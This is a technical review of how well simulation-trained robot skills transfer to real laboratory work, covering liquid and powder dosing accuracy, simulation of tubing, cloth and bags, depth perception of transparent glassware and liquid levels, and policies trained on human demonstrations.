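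### Comparison with a pipette

ISO 8655, the international standard for piston pipettes, limits the average error of a 1 mL pipette to 8 microlitres, or 0.8%, and the random variation between doses to 3 microlitres.

| Method | Target | Error | Share of target | What corrects the dose as it is dispensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mL pipette, ISO limit | 1 mL | 0.008 mL | 0.8% | Nothing, the piston sets the volume |
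| Coffee pot, Yang and colleagues | 100 g | 7.0 g | 7% | Wrist force and cameras |
| Beaker, Darvish and colleagues | None set, about 60 mL poured | 7.9 mL (spread) | 13% | Nothing |
| Spoon, *FLIP* | 15 and 20 mg | 2.1 mg | 12% | Balance |
| Optimised spoon, free-flowing powders, Radulov and colleagues (2026) | 15 mg | 0.8 mg | 5% | Balance |

The robots' errors, relative to the amount dispensed, were therefore roughly 6 to 16 times the pipette limit. The robots also worked with far larger volumes than a pipette handles. None of these experiments tested free pouring at the millilitre scale, where surface tension dominates.

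The simplest remedy is to give the robot a pipette. The piston then measures the volume, and the robot only has to put the tip in the right place, which simulators model much better than splashing. Similarly, in another test by Darvish and colleagues, a robot arm set up the racks and reservoir, and a commercial liquid handler did the dispensing. Pipettes also have limits, especially with thick or volatile liquids, and a simulator that fills the tip whenever it is submerged would not reveal them.

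An inaccurate dose is less of a problem when a scale records it. If a robot aims for 15 mg of a compound and delivers 14.2 mg, it can add 14.2 mL of solvent instead of 15 mL and still reach 1 mg per mL. The accuracy of the concentration then depends on the balance and the pipette rather than on how precisely the robot dispenses the powder. This works only when the protocol allows the total volume to vary. If the protocol requires a fixed amount of the compound, the robot can add more when the dose is too small but can't easily remove the excess when it is too large.

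## Transfer experiments with tubing, films, bags and gloves

Laboratory items such as pump tubing, sealing film, sample bags and gloves are deformable: they bend, stretch or fold when a robot handles them. Most transfer experiments with deformable objects have used cloth, rope or cable, so conclusions about laboratory items are partly inferred from results with those materials.

### Why soft objects are harder

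Six numbers describe a rigid vial's position and orientation, three for each. If a simulator divides a 40 cm tube into 1 cm pieces that can bend and twist against each other, it has to track 123 numbers, and a real robot's cameras may not see all the pieces.

Soft objects also touch themselves. A loop of tubing crosses itself, and the two sides of a bag lie flat against each other. A bag wall 0.05 mm thick, moving at 10 cm/s, travels its own thickness in half a millisecond, so a physics engine that checks for contact only every 2 milliseconds can let one side pass through the other.

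The shape of a soft object depends on its history. Tubing from a reel stays curved, and sealing film stays stretched after pulling stops.

Stiffness also varies between samples, and small differences in size have large effects. When a gripper holds a tube horizontally, the free end sags by about

δ = w L⁴ / (8 E I),  where I = π (R⁴ − r⁴) / 4

Here w is the tube's weight per metre, L the length beyond the gripper, E the stiffness of the material (its Young's modulus), and R and r the outer and inner radii. The end of a silicone tube with an outer diameter of 6 mm, an inner diameter of 4 mm and E = 3 MPa sags 0.9 mm if the robot grips it 5 cm from the end, but 14 mm if the robot grips it 10 cm away. Filling the tube with water increases the 14 mm sag to more than 20 mm. Adding 0.1 mm to the outside of the wall makes the tube 17% stiffer, but a camera would hardly show the extra thickness.

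### How simulators model soft objects

The simplest model is a net of point masses joined by springs. Its stiffness depends on how finely the modeller divides the object. Ten identical springs in a row stretch ten times as far as one under the same load, so doubling the number of points without changing the springs makes a cord twice as stretchy. Spring values fitted to one net are therefore wrong for a finer one.

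Position-based dynamics, the method Isaac Sim uses for liquids, moves an object's points directly until the distances between them are nearly right. The solver repeats these corrections a set number of times per step. More repetitions or shorter steps make the object stiffer, so its stiffness depends partly on the solver's settings.

Finite-element models divide an object into small blocks and calculate the forces in each from properties of the material, such as Young's modulus. A laboratory can measure these properties, but *Assembly Sequences Based on Multiple Criteria Against Products with Deformable Parts* (2020) notes that manual measurement is slow and that its accuracy affects the result. The blocks also have to be small. Dividing a 10 cm square of film 0.1 mm thick into 0.1 mm cubes produces a million of them. *WireCraft* (Zhu, ElMallah and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark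 for industrial wiring, uses blocks about 1 cm long for a wire 6 mm thick. A mesh this coarse could not represent the wall of a hollow tube.

Elastic-rod models suit tubing better. They treat the tube as a line that resists stretching, bending and twisting, with this energy per unit length:

U = ½ (EA ε² + EI κ² + GJ τ²)

ε is the stretch, κ the curvature beyond the tube's resting shape and τ the twist. EA, EI and GJ are the tube's resistance to each. The resting shape is a setting, so the model can include the curve that a tube keeps from its reel. However, the cross-section always stays round, so a simulated tube can't kink, close under a clamp or widen over a fitting.

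Many robotics simulators replace the rod with a chain of short rigid links joined by springy hinges, which runs quickly on an ordinary rigid-body engine. Zhu and colleagues warn that such a chain can become unstable when neighbouring links collide or contact forces build up. In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the resting angle of each hinge drift towards its current angle, so a bent cable stays partly bent. They acknowledge that their settings don't correspond to the usual material properties.

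### Simulated cloth compared with real cloth

Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation*, measured how much simulated cloth differs from real cloth. Two robot arms held a 50 × 70 cm rag by its corners and either flung it through the air or lowered it slowly and dragged it over a table, while a depth camera recorded its shape. The team repeated this with three fabrics and tuned four physics engines to match each recording. They then averaged the distance from each point of the simulated cloth to the nearest recorded point, with distance defined as the sum of the differences along the three axes.

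| Engine | Cloth model | Error, fast fling | Error, slow drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Springs | 6.7–7.9 cm | 7.6–8.3 cm |
| SOFA | Finite elements | 6.1–7.8 cm | 7.3–10.2 cm |
| Bullet | Finite elements | 11.6–15.5 cm | 7.8–9.7 cm |
| Flex | Position-based | 16.0–16.8 cm | 7.2–8.0 cm |
| *One real fabric compared with another* | | 2.3–5.4 cm | 1.8–2.4 cm |

The type of model doesn't predict the error, since finite elements did well in SOFA and badly in Bullet. The last row is more worrying because, even after tuning, every engine's cloth was further from the real cloth than a different real fabric was. Part of this difference may come from the camera, which can't see folds hidden behind other folds, so simulated points there have no recorded points nearby. The engines were also sensitive to their settings, and Blanco-Mulero and colleagues conclude that each needs retuning whenever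 the time step changes.

None of the three fabrics strongly resisted bending. While preparing the tests, the team found that only Bullet and MuJoCo could approximate stiff garments, which matters for simulating thick rubber gloves.

### Folding and hanging cloth

An early transfer experiment shows how such errors affect a robot. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Matas, James and Davison (2018) trained an arm entirely in the Bullet simulator, with randomized colours, lighting and camera positions, then tested it in 30 real attempts at each task.

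| Task | Success in simulation | Real grasps that held | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel up to a mark | 86% | 90% | 43% within 5 cm, 77% within 10 cm |
| Fold a face towel diagonally | 90% | 67% | 20% within 5 cm, 40% within 10 cm |
| Drape a cloth over a hanger | 77% | 77% | 47% |

Grasping was the main cause of failure. In simulation, the gripper had passed through the cloth or pushed it away, so the team attached the cloth to the fingers with invisible anchors and made 5% of grasps fail at random. On the real table, the fingers had to be within about 1 cm of the right height to grasp the cloth. The real cloth was also much stiffer than the simulated one, so movements that had worked in training crumpled it.

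### Routing and plugging in cables

Cable-handling skills have transferred better. Tao and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to press a cable into U-shaped clips, then ran it on a real arm without further training. The arm routed a nylon rope through one clip in 24 of 24 attempts, through two in 22 of 24 and through three in 18 of 24. An earlier system that learned from thousands of demonstrations succeeded in 19, 14 and 12 of 24 attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because Tao and colleagues gave their robot the position of every clip.

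The same policy routed an Ethernet cable and a charger cable through three clips in 18 of 24 attempts each, and a thicker HDMI cable in 14. A crude cable model was good enough partly because the robot did not need to predict far ahead how the cable would bend. It measured four points on the cable just behind the gripper and corrected its movement as the cable bent. Ordinary planning software handled the grasp and the movement between clips.

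Varying the starting position during training also helped. In a harder test with one clip and cables arriving at angles of up to 60 degrees, a policy trained without this variation succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, while one trained with variation of up to 40 cm succeeded in 15 of 20.

Tao and colleagues also changed how the policy controls the real arm. At each step they apply the policy's command to a simulated arm, then move the real arm to the resulting joint angles. This removes the need to match the real motor controller to the simulated one and stops the arm from hitting a clip. When they instead tuned the simulated controller to match the real one, an average error of 0.5 degrees per joint remained, which moves the gripper by 6 mm at 70 cm from a joint. The tuned version failed all 20 attempts, but succeeded in 10 of 20 when training had penalised collisions. Copying the simulated arm's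 joint angles makes the real arm stop and start, so that method suits only slow movements.

Zhu and colleagues had less success with policies that work from camera images. Those trained only in simulation transferred poorly, though the team reports no figures. They therefore trained policies on real demonstrations, with and without added simulated data, and tested each setting with 20 real attempts.

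| Task | Real demonstrations only | Best mixture with simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in an Ethernet-style connector | 15% | 80% |
| Press a wire into one clip | 45% | 65% |
| Lay a wire in a straight channel | 75% | 90% |

With so few attempts, only the first gain is too large to attribute to chance. The mixtures also contained more data in total, so the gain may not be due to simulation itself. Failures with the connector often began at the grasp. The robot reached the socket in 80 to 95% of attempts, but sometimes held the connector at an angle that kept it from going in.

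Much of the contrast between the two studies probably comes from vision. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues' policies succeeded in 82 to 96% of attempts at these three tasks when given exact positions. When the policies worked from images, the best result was 64% for the clip and 19% for the channel. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the cable's position separately. That measurement would be harder with clear tubing, since their method starts from a depth image.

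### Testing soft-object policies in reconstructed scenes

Simulation can also be used to score policies trained on real data. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, rebuilt real scenes for this purpose. They scanned the robot and table with a phone and turned the scan into a cloud of coloured blobs that can be viewed from any angle. They modelled each soft object as a dense net of springs and fitted each spring's stiffness to a video of a person handling the object.

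They then ran the same policies in the reconstructed scene and on the real robot, from 20 matched starting positions for packing a plush toy and 27 for routing a rope through a clip. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.944 for the toy and 0.901 for the rope, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. For the rope, the correlation was 0.237 in Isaac Lab, where it was modelled as a chain of links. Isaac Lab could not simulate the toy stably enough for the robot to complete the task.

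Both the physics and the appearance of the scene affected the correlation. Giving all the springs in the rope the same stiffness lowered it to 0.832, and leaving out the colour correction lowered it to 0.714. With the toy, wrong stiffness did more harm than wrong colours.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates helps to choose the better of two policies but doesn't guarantee that the simulated rates are accurate. For some policies, the two rates differed noticeably even though they followed the same trend. The spring net would also suit gloves better than sealing film, because a stretched glove returns to its original shape, as a spring does, and stretched film does not.

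### Connecting tubes

Pushing a tube onto a barbed fitting is a common laboratory task, and it strains every model described above. The tube has to widen over the barb, and it must not buckle on the way. If the robot grips the tube a distance L from the fitting, the tube buckles at a force of roughly

F = π² E I / (0.7 L)²

The silicone tube in the earlier example buckles at about 10 N when gripped 18 mm from the end, and at about 2.5 N when gripped 36 mm from the end. If pushing the tube over the barb takes 5 N, the first grip works and the second fails. A tube modeled as a chain of rigid links can buckle but can't widen, so the model gives no realistic value for the force needed at the barb.

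The closest hardware tests come from other fields, such as surgery. In *Automating Vascular Shunt Insertion with the dVRK Surgical Robot* (2022), a surgical robot pushed a flexible tube into the open end of an artificial blood vessel. It inserted the 8 mm tube in 19 of 20 attempts and the 14 mm tube, which fitted more tightly, in 16 of 20. The robot put the tube in at a tilt, straightened it and finished with a twist. Without the twist, the edge of the larger tube caught on the outside of the vessel's rim more often. The vessel has to open around the tube much as laboratory tubing opens around a barb. However, the success rates don't show how well skills transfer from simulation, because the robot followed a purpose-built sequence of movements.

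In *DeformerNet* (2023), a robot tried to join two soft tubes fixed to a table, but the ends did not line up perfectly. In *Hierarchical Deformation Planning and Neural Tracking for DLOs in Constrained Environments* (2025), a robot bent a silicone tube into a chosen shape using a model fitted to an HDMI cable. The model had no earlier data from the tube and adapted as the robot worked. This suggests that a laboratory might not need to calibrate for every kind of tubing, but the result is a single demonstration without a success rate, and shaping a tube is easier than attaching one.

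### Opening bags

Plastic bags are so hard to simulate that robots have mostly learned to open them on real ones. *ShakingBot* (2023) notes that it is difficult to model bags and to collect accurate data about them. In *AutoBag* (2022), a robot practised on a bag marked with ultraviolet paint, which let the system label its parts automatically. The robot then opened thin plastic bags and put at least one object inside in 16 of 30 attempts.

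*DextAIRity* (2022) describes a robot that opens bags by blowing air into them instead of pulling the film apart. It opened the bag in 60% of attempts after one puff and 88% after four, whereas shaking the bag generally failed. The bags were 37 to 51 cm across, and one was cotton. Laboratory sample bags are usually much smaller, and a jet of air could scatter a powder or contaminate a sterile sample.

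### Sealing film and gloves

None of the hardware experiments described here involves sealing film, a laboratory sample bag, a glove or a robot working through a glovebox port, and none connects laboratory tubing to its usual fitting. Laboratory simulations have mostly addressed other problems. *Labimus* (2026) models powder and working instruments, and *DexBioLab* adds flames, vapour and bubbles. *GRAFT* (2026), a study of fine manipulation, lists small working areas, transparent objects, specialised instruments and tightly constrained contact as the special difficulties of laboratory work, but not soft materials.

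Sealing film stretches permanently, sticks to itself and tears, which are among the hardest behaviours to simulate. Spring-net and elastic-rod models normally include none of these effects, so a modeller would have to add and measure each one, probably at more than one temperature.

A glove over a gripper changes the friction and puts a soft layer between the fingers and the vial. In a glovebox with gas 5 millibars above room pressure, the gas also pushes a glove in a 20 cm port outward with about 16 N, a force that a simulator without the glove leaves out. A robot arm reaching in through the port would work against that force the whole time, and a sensor in its wrist would register it along with the much smaller 0.4 N weight of a vial.

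### Designing around soft objects

Engineers can often remove the soft object from the task. A laboratory can put rigid quick-connect couplings on its tubing, use screw caps instead of sealing film, and keep samples in tubes instead of bags. It can clamp tubing close to its end so the end hardly sags, or mount the arm inside the glovebox so it needs no glove. The robot then mostly handles rigid parts in known positions, which simulators model better.

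These changes limit where the robot can work. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that knowing every clip's position in advance is reasonable in a factory with digital plans but less so in an unstructured space. A laboratory that moves its instruments every few weeks would have to remeasure the positions each time. New consumables also cost money, and a laboratory may have to repeat its validation if a protocol specifies a certain bag or seal.

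A coupling also solves only part of the original problem, because the tube still trails behind it and pulls on the gripper. Zhu and colleagues' connector task similarly involved a rigid plug on a flexible wire, and it was the hardest of their three tasks for the robot trained only on real demonstrations.

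## Perception tests on transparent glassware and liquid levels

A rigid vial in a known position is one of the easier objects to simulate, but on a real bench the robot usually has to find the vial first. Clear glass and plastic are among the hardest materials for its cameras to detect.

### Why depth cameras fail on clear objects

Many depth cameras on robot arms use active stereo. A projector throws a pattern of infrared dots over the scene and two infrared cameras photograph it. Software then matches each patch of dots in one image to the same patch in the other. The sideways shift d between the two images gives the distance z:

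z = f b / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and b is the distance between the cameras. With f = 640 and b = 50 mm, a surface 500 mm away shifts by 64 pixels and one 600 mm away shifts by 53.

Active stereo assumes that the projected dots land on the nearest surface. With a clear vial, most of the light passes through and the dots land on whatever is behind it. If the vial is 500 mm away and the background is 600 mm away, the software matches the dots on the background and returns 600 mm. The glass also bends the light by different amounts on the way to each camera, and at 600 mm a one-pixel mismatch changes the result by about 11 mm. Where the glass reflects a lamp, the glare hides the dots and the camera returns no depth reading.

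Sajjan, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *ClearGrasp*, sorted these failures into missing depth, which they attribute mostly to reflections, and background depth, caused by transparency. Background depth is harder to handle because a false reading of 600 mm looks like any other, whereas missing depth leaves an easily detected hole in the image.

### How a wrong depth becomes a missed grasp

The robot turns each pixel into a position in space. If a pixel lies u pixels to the right of the image centre, its sideways position is

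X = u z / f

Suppose the vial appears 128 pixels to the right of the image center. At its true distance of 500 mm, it is 100 mm to the right of the camera's axis. With the false reading of 600 mm, the robot calculates its position as 120 mm to the right and 100 mm too far back. The fingers then miss the vial, or the hand knocks it over on the way, because the collision check uses the same depth image and treats the vial's real position as empty.

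Smaller errors cause subtler failures, which *TransGraspNet* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes in a system for laboratory glassware. If the software outlines the vessel badly, depth readings from the background fall inside the outline and warp the reconstructed surface. The grasp planner then has the wrong direction for the glass wall and chooses a tilted or off-centre grip.

A finger slips when its push falls outside the friction cone, which for a friction coefficient of 0.3 means more than 17 degrees away from perpendicular to the glass. Hu and colleagues started from a depth network that misjudged the direction of the surface by 15.2 degrees on average, which would use up nearly all of that margin if the fingers followed the estimate. Their modified network reduced the average error to 8.4 degrees.

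### Repairing the depth image

Sajjan and colleagues trained a network on over 50,000 rendered images of clear plastic objects, varying the lighting and the surface underneath, and showed that it could correct real depth images. Their system finds the transparent pixels, deletes the camera's depth readings there, and fills the gap using the predicted slope of the surface and the reliable depth around it. To measure the true depth of real objects, they photographed each scene, then replaced every clear object with an identical spray-painted one in the same position.

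More recent systems have smaller errors, but they also use more real data. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily than a plain average does.

| System | Real test images | Depth error | Transparent objects in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajjan and colleagues | Objects also rendered for training | 39 mm | Rendered only |
| Sajjan and colleagues | New objects | 28 mm | Rendered only |
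| Hu and colleagues | Laboratory glassware | 18 mm | Rendered and real, then 200 real laboratory scenes |
| Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MIR-Depth* | 52 scenes of clear objects | 10.5 mm | 34,191 real images |

The rows use different images, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. On a public set of real images from the ClearGrasp project, the design by Hu and colleagues had an error of 43 mm, more than twice its error on laboratory glassware. The new objects in the second row were smaller than the familiar ones, and Sajjan and colleagues think this is why the error on the new objects was lower.

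Fu and colleagues start from an estimated depth for each pixel and compare it with candidate depths over one wide range and two narrow ones. The wide range can correct errors of tens of centimetres, which occur in strongly refracting interiors, and the narrow ranges recover detail at thin rims. The method gives little weight to the camera's own reading. Its average error was 6.8 mm, compared with 8.0 mm for the next best method.

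A 7 mm error is tolerable for a grasp, since a gripper that opens to 60 mm around a 25 mm vial has 17.5 mm to spare on each side. The same error is far too large for putting a tube into the rack in the earlier example.

In *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated the sensor faults that rendered depth images usually leave out. They rendered both infrared views with a projected dot pattern on the scene, then ran a standard matching algorithm on the pair, so gaps appeared for reasons similar to those in a real camera. The simulated images still had more missing pixels than the real ones. The team trained a model on one million of these images and two million real captures, and a robot hand using it picked up clear glassware and reflective bowls.

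Another approach estimates depth from colour images instead of using the depth sensor. *Diffusion Knows Transparency* (2025) adapts a video-generating model to do this. The model gives only relative depth (which points are nearer, and in what proportion), so the team used a printed marker of known size to convert it to metres. Two robot arms then used these depths to grasp clear, shiny and matt objects on three kinds of table surface, with better results than when they used two other colour-based depth models.

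### Grasp success

In the tests by Sajjan and colleagues, the robot picked from piles of three to five clear objects, with 50 attempts for each condition. A two-fingered gripper succeeded in 12% of attempts with the camera's raw depth and 72% with the corrected depth. A suction cup improved from 64% to 86%. The team trained the grasping network on 500 real attempts for each condition, so only the depth correction was trained on rendered glass.

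Hu and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the robot lifted the vessel, held it for three seconds, carried it 20 cm and set it down upright. The robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts (96%) in simple scenes and 43 of 50 (86%) in cluttered ones. In a separate demonstration, it carried a half-full flask and a half-full bottle at 0.5 m/s without spilling. At these success rates, a protocol that moves ten vessels without retries would succeed about two-thirds of the time in simple scenes and about a fifth of the time in cluttered ones.

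Neither study reports grasp success separately for vessels that the network had never seen, so the evidence on unseen objects is mostly about depth. Sajjan and colleagues tested new objects, as the table shows, and Fu and colleagues found lower errors than rival methods on four image datasets they had not used in training.

### Finding the vessel and its contents

A robot that works with liquids also has to find what is inside the vessel. *Computer vision-based recognition of liquid surfaces and phase boundaries in transparent vessels* (2014) did this with hand-written rules, but someone first had to supply the vessel's outline. *Computer Vision for Recognition of Materials and Vessels in Chemistry Lab Settings* (2020) replaced the rules with networks trained on Vector-LabPics, a set of 2,187 photographs with outlines of each vessel and each material in it. The networks found vessels well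 and could tell liquids from solids, but were much worse at telling layered liquids apart, which a robot must do to perform a liquid-liquid extraction.

The dataset later grew to about 8,000 images. Much other work on transparent objects uses household scenes. For example, *GCA-Trans*, a 2026 model that outlines transparent objects for robots, uses a benchmark whose classes include windows, cups and water bottles but no flasks or pipettes.

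Eppel, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting 3D shapes, masks, and properties of materials, liquids, and objects*, compared training on rendered images alone with training that also included Vector-LabPics. They rendered 50,000 images of randomly shaped vessels containing liquids or objects, in varied settings including fields and parking lots. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true outlines, measured as in Schenck and Fox's water tests.

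| Measure | Rendered test images, mixed training | Real photographs, mixed training | Real photographs, rendered training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in vessel shape | 8.0% | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Overlap of vessel outline | 96% | 87% | 80% |
| Overlap of solid contents | 63% | 55% | 52% |

Training without real photographs reduced shape accuracy only slightly. But the shape error is measured after rescaling the prediction to fit the true vessel, so a network could score well and still place the vessel at the wrong distance. The real photographs also contained no liquids, because Eppel and colleagues measured a vessel's contents by placing it upside down over an object and later lifting it off, which is impossible with water.

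### What a millimetre of liquid is worth

In a vessel with straight walls and inner radius r, an error Δh in the level changes the estimated volume by

ΔV = π r² Δh

| Vessel | Inner diameter | Volume of 1 mm | Share of a 10 mL sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mL measuring cylinder | 13 mm | 0.13 mL | 1.3% |
| 250 mL beaker | 66 mm | 3.4 mL | 34% |

The same 10 mL is 75 mm deep in the cylinder and 3 mm deep in the beaker, so a robot should read volumes in narrow vessels where it can.

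The meniscus, the curved edge where a liquid meets the wall, also biases level readings. Water climbs clean glass, and in both vessels its edge stands 3 to 4 mm above the flat part of the surface. The correct reading is at the bottom of the curve, so a robot that reads the top edge overestimates the volume by about 0.4 mL in the cylinder and 13 mL in the beaker. On many plastics the surface is nearly flat, so a correction learned on glass would be wrong there.

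The camera's height also affects the reading. If the camera looks down at 10 degrees, the far edge of the liquid in the beaker appears almost 12 mm higher than the near edge. Labels usually make the reading too low, because the visible liquid ends at the bottom of the label even if the true level is higher. On a bottle as wide as the beaker, a label 40 mm tall can hide 137 mL.

Language models that read instruments from photographs make similar mistakes. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that the models it tested usually recognised a measuring cylinder, its units and its scale, but sometimes miscounted the small divisions or read the wrong edge of the meniscus. Sometimes two errors cancelled out and gave the right answer, so a test that checks only the final number would overstate the models' reliability. Newer models may do better.

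### The 2024 test with transparent containers

Schober, Güldenring and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting*, combined vision with simulated pouring to automate cell culture. They trained one network on about 14,500 rendered images and the Vector-LabPics photographs to outline the vessel, its opening and the liquid, and to estimate their depth. A second network converted these outputs into millilitres. It needed real data, so the team photographed twelve kinds of container holding 3 to 600 mL and weighed them to find the true volume, producing 5,451 labelled images.

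The average error was 17% of the volume, or 9% when the network also received the container's capacity. With outlines but no depth, the error was 24%. The first network's outlines of the liquid overlapped the true ones by 91% in glass and 84% in plastic, and images with worse outlines tended to have larger volume errors. All the images showed the same twelve kinds of container, so the results are little evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for an unfamiliar one.

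The team simulated 6,805 pours, and for each request the robot replayed the closest match without feedback. For a culture flask, the closest simulated pour typically differed from the request by about 2 mL, counting spills. The real robot's average error was 21% when pouring from the flask and 52% when pouring from a media bottle. When the vision system also estimated the starting volume, the average error for 30 mL requests was 71%.

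Schober and colleagues conclude that the system is unsuitable for precise experiments because the errors of the two parts add up. The robot still completed ten of ten media changes and nine of ten runs in which it split a culture into new flasks, so a completed workflow is weak evidence that each flask received the right volume.

### Rendered images compared with simulated physics

In this study, vision transferred much better than physics. The outlines overlapped by 92% on rendered images and 90% on real ones, whereas the pours became several times less accurate on the real robot. This comparison is limited because the two measures aren't on the same scale and a third of the first network's training images were real. But the shape results of Eppel and colleagues also suggest that vision transfers well, as do the results of Sajjan and colleagues, whose depth errors were no larger on real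 images than on rendered ones.

This is probably because the physics of light in glass is simpler than the physics of contact. A ray tracer needs little more than the shape of the glass and its refractive index, and randomizing the lighting and backgrounds covers much of the rest. Errors also build up less, because a network can process each image independently, while early errors in a simulated pour or slide carry forward.

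In tests by Sajjan and colleagues, outlines transferred less well. For familiar objects, the overlap between predicted and true transparent areas fell from 93% on rendered images to 63% on real ones. The network still found 96% of the transparent pixels, but it also marked many opaque ones as transparent, such as bright patterns in the objects' shadows. These errors did little harm to the depth estimates, because deleting some good readings matters less than keeping false ones. They would matter more to a robot using the outline to measure a liquid.

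Rendered images therefore seem good enough for teaching a robot to find and grasp a vessel, and seem to work better for that than simulated physics does for teaching it to pour. Rendered images alone have not produced millimetre accuracy, and the systems with the lowest errors described here all trained partly or wholly on real images.

### Known positions and other substitutes

A simulated benchmark can skip this problem by giving the policy the exact position of every object. In the wiring tests described earlier, simulated policies did far better with exact positions than with images. A high score on simulated glassware with exact positions measures movement and planning, but not whether the robot could find the glass.

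Real laboratories often provide positions by other means, such as fiducial markers, which are printed patterns of known size. A camera can calculate a marker's position and angle from its corners. Markers work best on racks and instruments, since a curved vial has little room for one. Errors in the measured angle cause larger position errors farther from the marker, so an error of one degree shifts the estimated position of a tube 300 mm away by about 5 mm.

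A robot doesn't need a camera to find glassware kept in fixed racks. Schober and colleagues gave the flasks and lids dedicated holders and used vision mainly to estimate volume. This works as long as people put things back in the right place.

Some policies learn directly from colour images without estimating depth. In *GRAFT*, a robot practised four laboratory tasks for 45 minutes each, with objects up to 30 mm from their usual positions. It succeeded in 33 of the last 40 practice attempts, including 9 of 10 at loading a centrifuge tube. These attempts involved only small shifts on a familiar bench and did not include new vessels.

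A robot can weigh a liquid instead of reading its level. A balance accurate to 0.01 g measures water to within 10 microlitres, a far smaller error than any camera result above, and labels and meniscuses don't affect it. But the robot has to know the empty vessel's mass and the liquid's density. If it treats 100 mL of ethanol as water, it will record 79 mL. A balance also can't show where one liquid layer ends and the next begins, so an extraction still needs a camera or another sensor.

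## Trials of policies trained on human demonstrations

A robot can learn a task from recordings of people doing it on a real bench instead of practising in a simulator. The recordings include real refraction in glass and real dripping liquid, so nobody has to model either. Making them takes human time, and the resulting policy may work only in conditions close to the recorded ones.

### Recording demonstrations

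In teleoperation, a person controls the robot while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Suzuki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation*, used a leader-follower system, in which a person moves one set of arms and the robot's two arms copy the movement.

People can record demonstrations without a robot by using a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. The images show the same kind of fingers that the robot will use, but the person may hold the gripper at angles the arm can't reach. Video of bare hands is the cheapest to collect but the hardest to use, because a hand moves differently from a gripper and can do things a gripper can't.

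### Behaviour cloning and drift

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded situation. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, write the quantity to minimise as

L = −(1/N) Σ log π(a_i | o_i)

Here o_i is the sensor readings at one instant, a_i is the person's action at that instant, π(a_i | o_i) is the probability of that action under the policy, and N is the number of recorded instants. Training needs no reward or physics engine.

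The weakness of these policies is that they can drift. A small error moves the gripper to a position that few recordings cover, which makes the next action more likely to be wrong. In the worst case the policy never recovers, and if it leaves the demonstrated path with probability ε at each of T steps, it spends on average about εT²/2 steps off the path. With ε = 0.0001 and 50 commands per second, a ten-second movement spends about 12 of its 500 steps off the path. A 40-second movement spends about 190 of its 2,000 steps off the path, or 15 times as many for a movement four times as long.

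Many policies reduce drift by predicting a short run of actions at once, so they make fewer decisions that could go wrong. Suzuki and colleagues' policy predicts 32 actions, or 0.64 seconds of movement. With a longer run, it would make fewer decisions but react more slowly to a slipping tube.

The ability to react during a task matters a great deal. When the robot only replayed a recorded movement, it failed all 30 attempts at three laboratory tasks. But the trained policy resumed cleaning a test tube after someone turned the tube in the gripper.

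### Pretraining, then fine-tuning

A few hundred demonstrations are too few to teach a network to interpret images from scratch, so most teams start with a pretrained model. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with a model that already handled images and text. They first trained it on large collections of robot recordings, with movements written as discrete codes, much like words. They then attached a second network that produces smooth movements, and trained it on robot recordings and demonstrations from a simulated laboratory. Finally, they recorded 50 real demonstrations for each task.

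The second network learns by flow matching. Take a demonstrated run of actions A and some random noise ε, and mix them:

X = τA + (1 − τ)ε

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration). The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction. This helps when people solve a task in more than one way. If half the demonstrations pass a beaker on the left and half on the right, a policy that averaged them would hit the beaker, whereas different noise can lead to either route.

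The simulated laboratory draws liquid as a coloured shape inside each vessel and moves it to the receiving vessel when the pour succeeds. Demonstrations recorded in it can show how to tilt a beaker, but they do not include drips or surface tension.

### Practising on the real robot

Reinforcement learning on the robot can correct errors that remain after imitation learning. *GRAFT* started with a pretrained VLA and ten teleoperated demonstrations per task, then added 45 minutes of practice. When the robot seemed unlikely to recover, a person took over. The correction was added to the demonstrations, but the attempt did not count as a success.

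During practice, a second network Q, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow an action. The policy then minimises

½ ‖a − π(s)‖² − Q(s, π(s))

where s is the current situation and a is a recorded action. The first term keeps the policy close to what people and earlier successful attempts did, along with some failures, and the second favours actions that the critic rates highly. During training, the system also received outlines of the important regions, such as a pipette tip or the mouth of a tube.

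Four versions of the policy practised for the same length of time. The basic version succeeded in 4 of its last 40 attempts, and one that generated actions in a single step succeeded in 20. Adding the important regions as one merged outline raised this to 23, and keeping the regions separate gave the 33 reported earlier. Most of the gain from 23 to 33 came from loading a centrifuge tube, where successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 10. On the other three tasks combined, these two versions succeeded in 21 and 24 of 30 attempts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

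### Results on laboratory tasks

| Study | Task | Human and robot practice | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | Scrub a test tube with a brush | 500 demonstrations | 8/10 |
| | Pick up a loose tube and rack it | 400 demonstrations | 9/10 |
| | Spoon powder into a tube | 400 demonstrations | 9/10 |
| *GRAFT* | Lift the lid off a Petri dish | 10 demonstrations, 45 minutes | 9/10 |
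| | Load a centrifuge tube | 10 demonstrations, 45 minutes | 9/10 |
| | Transfer a liquid | 10 demonstrations, 45 minutes | 8/10 |
| | Attach a pipette tip | 10 demonstrations, 45 minutes | 7/10 |

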